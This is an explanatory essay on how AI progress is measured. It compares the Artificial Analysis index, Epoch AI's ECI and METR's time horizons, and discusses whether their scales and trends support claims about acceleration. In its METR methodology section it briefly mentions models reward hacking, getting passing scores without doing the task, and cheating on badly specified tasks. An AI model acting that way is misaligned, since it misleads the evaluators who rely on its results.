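Because Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, it can also measure and publish each model's average cost, time and output per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting and cost $10.04 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27. At low effort, Opus cost $0.98 a task but scored only 35. A buyer willing to spend about a dollar a task would therefore do much better with Sol, which ability scores alone would not show.

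For buyers with narrower needs, Artificial Analysis offers six other indexes, for finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. It sets the weights in each index by how often each capability comes up in that field's work. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the main index, 35% of the strategy and operations index, and none of the engineering index.

These choices can reverse the order of two models. In early November, Grok 4.7 led GPT-6.1 Terra by 55 to 50 for strategy and operations but trailed it by 42 to 54 for engineering.

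The specialised indexes are less specialised than their names suggest, because they mostly reuse the general tests. In the legal index, 30% of the weight comes from questions about law and 25% from AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are business projects. Artificial Analysis runs a test in which models produce legal documents, but the legal index doesn't include it.

### Comparisons with the other measures

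No published study appears to have systematically compared the Intelligence Index with the ECI or METR's time horizons, so the claim that the index is the most useful measure available is untested against its main alternatives.

Published scores allow a few spot checks of the Intelligence Index against the ECI. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, whereas Astra is slightly ahead on the ECI. These gaps are so small that the indices hardly disagree. Comparing Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 is more revealing, because whether the indices agree depends on which tests Artificial Analysis had selected at the time. Astra is clearly ahead on the ECI, but on the Intelligence Index it trailed Fable 5.1 in September and had overtaken it by version 5.

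The blogger datamager came closer to a direct comparison of the two methods by fitting a response model to Artificial Analysis's scores for each test, taken from archived leaderboards going back to 2025. On the resulting scale, which sets OpenAI's o1 at 1,200, the best model's score rose from 1,571 with GPT-5 to 1,900 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, the top score on the Intelligence Index fell from 69 to 61 as Artificial Analysis added harder tests. Both series use the same company's test results, so the difference in direction comes from the method. This doesn't show that 1,900 is the right number. Datamager kept older models' scores fixed when new tests arrived, so their stability isn't independent evidence that the scale is accurate.

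Even with a response model, a trend can be much less reliable than a ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a response model to estimate the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then calculated how fast prices had fallen for a given level of quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. Zhu then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models changed enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

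## The case for measuring AI by human task time

METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, unlike the two composite indices. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR proposed the measure in March 2025, when the best models outperformed experts on most exam-style questions but couldn't reliably do even the routine computer work of a remote assistant. METR's explanation was that AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for multi-step tasks, often had the knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. Longer tasks usually involve more steps, so a task's length should predict failure, and it did. The models of the time succeeded at almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, and at fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

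Managers already plan work in hours and days, so they can compare a time horizon with the tasks they might hand over to AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say the key idea of METR's chart is its link to an outside scale, human time. They cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example of this approach. The ECI has no such link, but it can include benchmarks that nobody has timed.

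Tasks can take people anywhere from seconds to weeks, so task time can place models of very different ability on one scale. On the same suite of tasks, METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which is about 90 times as long.

METR also pointed out that when horizons grow exponentially, large measurement errors shift forecasts only modestly. If every horizon were overstated tenfold, models would need 3.3 more doublings to reach a given length. At one doubling every seven months, the pace METR first reported, that would delay the forecast by about two years.

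### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a program to score. Each must be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

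METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task typically gets about four human attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. For example, times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while their ordinary mean is 70. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took on the task while checking that it worked.

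These human times are a weak point of the method. METR averages only successful attempts, so the time spent by people who get stuck and give up isn't counted, and hard tasks can look shorter than they are. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

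The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look too short and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

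Next, METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Staff adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. They check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task, and re-score those runs where necessary. The evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

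The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. σ is again the logistic function, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. METR fits a separate slope for each model, whereas the ECI has one for each benchmark. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family, because tasks in the same family tend to be similar.

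Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so log₂ 60 − log₂ 15 = 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 77%. The same calculation gives these chances for other lengths:

| Task length in human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
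| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Solving the formula for task length gives the 80% horizon. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings. Halving 60 minutes 2.31 times leaves about 12 minutes, so the model has a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability and a 12-minute horizon at 80%. With a steeper slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 23 minutes.

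METR fits a separate slope for each model, so two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. This flexibility may not be worthwhile. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method with a version that gives all models the same slope, and the shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Under a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a separate chart of 80% horizons would add no information.

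At 99% reliability, the model in the example would have a horizon of only 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% reliability at any task length.

The curve roughly indicates which tasks are worth delegating. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a sixth as long as doing the task, and that a person redoes whatever the agent gets wrong. Delegating a one-hour task then takes 10 minutes of checking plus a 50% chance of spending an hour redoing it, or 40 minutes on average instead of 60. A four-hour task takes 40 minutes of checking plus a 77% chance of spending four hours redoing it, or about 225 minutes on average instead of 240. Delegation saves a third of the time on the first task and almost nothing on the second.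 Quicker checking would make longer tasks worth delegating too, so the 50% horizon isn't the point at which delegation stops saving time.

### TH1, TH1.1 and TH2

The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA contains short software tasks, and HCAST contains a broader set of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks in machine learning. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

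Only 14 TH1 tasks took eight hours or more, and the lengths of six of them came from human attempts. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were also only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models' horizons moved through in 2025. It argues against drawing large conclusions about the pace of AI or the merits of individual models from so few tasks.

METR (2026) released TH1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 existing tasks, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had human times for only five of these and estimated the other 26.

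Nguyen and Fithian put the share of TH1.1 tasks whose length is an expert's estimate at 29%, or about 66 tasks. If 26 of these are in the longest group, roughly a fifth of the shorter tasks have estimated lengths, compared with more than four-fifths of the longest. Task lengths are therefore least certain in the range where the strongest models are measured. METR also had too few long tasks to measure those models precisely, and it warns that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

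TH2 followed in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, because timing several skilled people on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, and some of them would fail.

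### Horizons so far

METR's first published trend, covering models from 2019 to early 2025, showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months. More recently, it has doubled about every four months. As with the ECI, the estimates of each model's horizon don't use release dates.

These are METR's TH1.1 estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
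| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Later models soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of roughly a human work week on TH2, which has longer tasks.

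The time horizon of AI agents grew from one hour to a 40-hour week in about a year and a half, faster than METR's first trend implied, although the two measurements used different task suites. In March 2025, METR wrote that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or about three years at the original pace.

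### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long people need for a task, though they are often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things.

The model in the worked example, which has a one-hour horizon, would complete 14% of eight-hour tasks and fail 9% of four-minute ones. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way.

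A 50% time horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, running an agent repeatedly and keeping the best result helps less than the 50% figure suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time, but extra attempts by GPT-5 could not raise the share of tasks solved much above two-thirds.

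A model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a day of an employee's work. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, while an employee who knows it might finish the same task much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

The figures apply only to the kinds of work in the suite. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming might have a horizon of minutes or seconds elsewhere.

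### Clean tasks and messy work

Many critics think METR's tasks are too unlike real work for their lengths to mean much. The commentator Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that work inside AI companies is far messier than METR's tasks and that models' horizons on it are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

This objection is stronger because of how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, and it has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. TH1 and TH1.1 also needed tasks that a computer could check, so METR was sampling the kind of work at which models were likely to improve fastest.

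METR accepts much of this. It calls its tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The defence of time horizons is that their growth rate is more trustworthy than their level. When METR split the original task suite by messiness, it found similar trends in the subsets, though with more noise. If messy work cut every model's horizon to a tenth, the line on a logarithmic chart would be lower but just as steep, and each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later. This defence fails if the penalty for messiness is growing, as Naam believes.

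METR also checked its trend against the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Horizons there doubled in under three months, faster than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that at least part of the difference comes from how people estimated the task times. The estimates left out the time needed to get to know the codebase, which takes up a larger share of a short task than of a long one. They therefore understated short tasks by a larger proportion, which exaggerated the growth in horizons. The check supports rapid growth on more realistic tasks, but not the exact rate.

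In November 2026, METR tested models' judgement directly. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task close to its own researchers' daily work, and had those researchers score the results. METR rated designs from the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, its staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

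Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The tests strengthen the case that a week-long horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that an AI can do a week of research. They are less helpful for measuring speed, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress but isn't measured in units of time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

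## The case that neither scale measures how much better a model is

Even a measure with a familiar unit may not show how much better one model is than another. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argues that no existing measure does. He accepts that the ECI and METR's time horizons put models in roughly the right order, but he objects to treating the distances between models as amounts of capability.

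### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a metre or a lap behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise in temperature from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Ten seconds is twice as long as five, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because Celsius has no true zero.

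*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines these types by the changes that leave a scale's meaning intact. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An interval scale can therefore have an arbitrary zero and unit, and Lewis doesn't object to the ECI's.

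Claims about the pace of AI progress require more than a ranking of models. "Linear" progress means equal gains in equal times, and "accelerating" progress means larger gains in each successive period, so both require a scale on which the sizes of gains can be compared. "Exponential" progress means gains proportional to the level already reached, which also requires a true zero.

Suppose four models come out six months apart, with 50% time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The last column uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.6.

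| Model | Time horizon | Doublings from one hour | Chance of passing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 65% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 77% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 86% |

In hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress is accelerating. In doublings, a logarithmic scale, every gain is 1, so progress is steady. In the last column, the gains are 15, 12 and 9 percentage points, so progress is slowing down. All three columns rank the models in the same order. Further testing of these models couldn't show which spacing is right, because each column can be calculated from any of the others.

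Lewis says a measure of capability has to get two links right, one from the score to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Imprecise links are enough to rank people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Sprinting is a rare case where both links are precise, so a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, a stopwatch measures a player's running speed exactly, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed.

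### ECI points and IQ points

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. The makers of a classical IQ test rank people by total score and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Scores of 115, 130 and 145 are higher than those of about 84%, 97.7% and 99.9% of people. The gaps between these scores are equal because the test-makers chose a bell curve. If they had reported percentiles instead, the first gap would be about six times the second.

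The ECI uses a logistic curve, in place of the bell curve, to convert benchmark scores into units of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as about two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, which would make the second rise less than half the size of the first. The benchmark data give little basis for choosing between the two shapes.

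Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Most models have scores on several benchmarks of different difficulty, and any sensible curve gives a similar overall picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank also does, because the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks are a bad measure of speed, because progress would appear much faster if a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one.

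The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why the same rise in score should represent the same gain in ability on every kind of test. If the true shapes change as benchmarks get harder, the fit could make accelerating progress look linear, or linear progress look accelerating. Without the assumption, the data can rank models by ability but can't show how far apart they are.

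Educational testers have the same trouble when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Children's learning can appear to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method, and little in the data shows which is right. Testers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, far more data than the ECI has.

Even if the logistic curve fitted perfectly, the spacing would still be a choice. Define a model's strength as S = e^C and a benchmark's as T = e^D. With a slope of 1, the logistic formula becomes

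P = S / (S + T)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so equal steps become growing ones. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the psychometrician Lord, writing in 1975, for the general point that any order-preserving transformation of a latent trait gives an equally valid model. It also cites an opposing view, that statements about the odds of answering correctly are meaningful in themselves.

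Chess has both kinds of scale. Elo ratings correspond to C, and Bradley–Terry strengths correspond to S. A player with twice another's strength has two-to-one odds of beating them. The philosopher Toby Ord finds strengths more natural. In a comment on Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he points out that linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the underlying quantity.

The same conversion would make the ECI's steady rise exponential. On the original scale, the frontier gained 0.55 units a year, which converts to a rise in strength of about 73% a year. Even the 73% depends on a convention, the choice of WinoGrande as the benchmark with a slope of 1.

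### One model step larger than all earlier progress

Time horizons avoid the problem of an arbitrary unit, but Lewis argues that hours give absurd results as a measure of capability. In the estimates Lewis uses, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

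Lewis admits that this example may be unfair. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and at 80% reliability the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But other pairs of models have the same problem. If horizons double every four months, the latest four months always add as many hours as all earlier progress. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

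The usual caveats about time horizons don't change this result, because a penalty for messy work that shrinks every horizon by the same factor leaves the relative sizes of the steps unchanged. Changing the result requires a nonlinear transformation of the scale, such as taking logarithms.

Lewis thinks logarithms come closer to what people ordinarily mean by ability. A child still learning the times tables may take many times longer than an adult to multiply two numbers, and an adult without mathematical training may need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves quickly. Few people would say the differences in mathematical ability are as large as the differences in time. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them. Steady gains in a model's ability would then produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

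The logarithm of the horizon is also close to an ordinary test score. Lewis finds that each additional 6% on METR's suite corresponds to roughly one doubling. Lewis therefore considers the steep curve of horizons in hours and the nearly straight line of the ECI to be essentially the same graph with different vertical axes.

Taking logarithms doesn't guarantee equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale also assumes a logistic curve, so the result shows that two reasonable scales disagree, but not that either has the true spacing.

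### What could justify a scale

Lewis's argument conflicts with Epoch AI's claim that the ECI is linear, meaning that a jump of a given size is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also treats a change in a trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down, though it adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

The claim of linearity has some merit. If the fitted curves are right, ten ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the ten points fall. This is a real regularity that further evidence could disprove. But it concerns the odds of passing benchmark tasks, and nothing in the way the index is built makes equal changes in those odds equally impressive.

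In the only comparison with people's impressions, the scores matched them poorly. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore about 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis argues that the intervals were artefacts of the statistical model. Impressions are weak evidence, but they are relevant here because Epoch AI itself used the word "impressive".

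Another defence judges a scale by how well it predicts. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* warned against inferring speed-ups from benchmark charts whose units are arbitrary. A commenter replied by asking for a counterexample in which a simple transformation of the scale makes past progress a straight line, but the line then predicts poorly.

Physics gives this defence some support. Lewis describes how mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly, because the liquids don't expand in perfect proportion to temperature or to each other. Scientists arrived at a better scale by improving theory and instruments together. One reader of Lewis's essay questioned whether even the Kelvin scale is uniquely correct, since for some purposes going from 10 to 100 kelvin is as big a change as going from 100 to 1,000. On this view, a good scale makes many regularities simple. The ECI does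 this for a few, because its scores rise roughly in a straight line both over time and with the logarithm of training compute.

Good predictions justify using a scale for forecasting. In the example of the four models, someone who extends the trend in doublings expects the next horizon to be 16 hours, while someone who repeats the last gain in hours expects 12. The next model's horizon will show which forecast is closer. But a forecast of 16 hours is the same whether the chart shows hours or doublings, so its success wouldn't prove that the next model was as big a step as the last.

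The best defence of hours is that they mean something outside the test. Vaintrob exempts time horizons from most of the criticism for this reason. Hilton's post gives another reason to treat hours as a natural unit of strength. In its simple model, a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part, and the hardest part decides whether the AI succeeds. The chance of success is then S / (S + T), where S is the AI's strength and T is proportional to the task's length. This predicts a slope of 1 when task length is in natural logarithms, and the fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Hilton acknowledges that real agents also fail on the easier parts.

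This defence works for claims about task length. "The horizon has doubled" is a meaningful statement about which tasks a model can do, whatever one thinks of capability, but it doesn't imply that the model is twice as useful. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies put AI's effect on software engineers' productivity anywhere from −20% to +20%, with many caveats.

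Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because people already care about money and jobs. But using a good unit doesn't make it safe to extrapolate a trend. According to one reply to the essay, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years if its current trend continued.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some common claims about AI progress hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, and others don't.

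| Claim | Holds on every order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| This model is more capable than that one | Yes |
| One company reached another's level seven months later | Yes |
| The best model has not improved for a year | Yes |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-3 to GPT-4 | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress is speeding up, or slowing down | No |

The claim about a company's delay still holds because the delay is measured in calendar months. For the same reason, the date on which a model first passes a given threshold doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale. Both claims still require the measure to rank models correctly.

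Theories of runaway AI progress depend more on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a common model in which capability A grows at a rate of kA^r. A grows linearly if r is 0, grows exponentially if r is 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time if r is greater than 1. But if A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the value of r depends on which scale is used. Some recent models avoid this problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, which has a real unit. Ord points out that these models then describe an explosion in efficiency or labour, which is not the same as an explosion in intelligence.

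Lewis thinks some order-preserving scales are more plausible than others. People can compare some intervals without a unit: the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. A claim that holds on all the plausible scales is stronger than one that holds on only a favoured scale. Faster growth in doublings always means faster growth in hours, but the reverse isn't true. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is therefore stronger evidence of acceleration than an upward bend in a plot of hours.

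A sudden change of pace is also harder to dismiss than a gradual one. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, it does so on every smoothly stretched version of the scale, because the stretching is the same just before and just after the change. A scale can create a sudden change only if the scale itself has a kink, for instance where easy tests give way to harder ones. Lewis suspects this happened to both measures in 2024.

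## Whether the two trends rise and speed up together

Both public measures show frontier progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and considers this consistent with a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizons that October. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) uses the ECI to check whether the horizons sped up only because they measure coding, on which AI companies concentrate. The post presents the ECI as some reassurance because it is a broader index and sped up at about the same time. If Lewis is right that both scales have a kink in 2024, this agreement provides little reassurance.

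We can compare changes of pace in the ECI and the time horizon without converting ECI points into hours, because dividing the pace after a change by the pace before it cancels the units. For example, a rise from 8 to 16 ECI points a year and a rise from 1.5 to 3 horizon doublings a year are both twofold speed-ups.

### A straight line and an exponential curve

The ECI's frontier rises in something close to a straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially. These are the same pattern if every extra ECI point multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Let C be the frontier's ECI score, h its time horizon, and a and b two constants. The ECI is then linked linearly to the logarithm of the horizon:

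ln h = a + bC

If C starts at C₀ and rises by v points a year, then after t years

h = e^(a + bC₀) × e^(bvt)

The first factor is fixed. The second grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / (bv) years.

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, if the frontier rose by 10 points a year, the horizon would double every six months. If the frontier sped up to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, so progress would be 1.5 times as fast on both measures.

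If the relationship between the two series is linear, they should change pace on the same date and by the same factor. A nonlinear relationship would allow them to differ. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so a model that progressed through that range would gain nearly four doublings of its horizon with little gain in ability.

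Two straight lines on a chart are weak evidence that the trends agree, because analysts take the logarithm of time horizons partly to make that trend straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this reason for taking logarithms of METR's horizons. Because the logarithm isn't chosen to make the two trends change pace together, a shared change of pace is better evidence that they agree.

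### The April 2024 breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast ECI scores rose across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. To include models from before 2023, which the public index omits because they have few benchmark scores, Epoch AI relaxed its inclusion rules and re-estimated all the scores. It then fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on release. It tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and chose the one that gave the smallest total squared error.

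To see how uncertain the result was, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random samples of the dataset, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

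Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. One line scored 48.8 on AIC and 50.4 on BIC, and two lines scored 43.6 and 47.0. Those differences amount to odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a change of pace. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 frontier models 2,000 times, two lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

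The odds probably overstate the evidence for a breakpoint somewhat. Both scores count the breakpoint's date as one ordinary parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates gives many chances to find a good fit by luck.

The estimate for the slower period also rests on very few models. Six of the 17 record-setters came out before the breakpoint, and four of those six date from before 2023. For one of the four, Megatron-Turing NLG, the interval runs from 94 to 127 points. Excluding the pre-2023 models doesn't substantially change Epoch AI's conclusions, but it leaves even fewer points on the first line. A lull after GPT-4 also makes the bend sharper. GPT-4 set a record of 125.8 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.8 points. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, part of the later speed-up was a return to the trend.

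Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration with the original version of the method. This suggests that the acceleration doesn't depend on the details of the fit, but it isn't independent evidence about AI progress, because the ECI grew out of their work and uses the same collection of benchmark scores.

### METR's later and smaller speed-up

Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in METR's data in October 2024. The ECI's interval for the size of the speed-up barely includes 40%, and its interval for the date excludes October 2024. Both series have so few frontier models that differences of this size could be chance.

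Some of the mismatch is visible in individual models. These are Epoch AI's figures for models that appear in both datasets, with horizons from METR's first suite, TH1:

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
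| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

Over long stretches the two columns agree quite well, and both rose more than twice as fast after o1-preview as before it. In the 18 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, the ECI rose by about 6 points a year and the horizon doubled about every nine months. In the 11 months from o1-preview to GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 16 points a year and the horizon doubled every four months.

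Over shorter periods, the ECI and the time horizon rise at different rates. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, the ECI gained 12 points while the horizon doubled. From o1 to GPT-5, the ECI gained 8 points while the horizon nearly quadrupled. Claude Opus 4.5 then had twice GPT-5's horizon with the same ECI. The ECI rose fastest in the second half of 2024 and the horizon in 2025, which fits the later breakpoint in METR's data. Some of the difference is noise, and some may arise because METR ran the OpenAI reasoning models at medium effort while the ECI uses scores at high effort.

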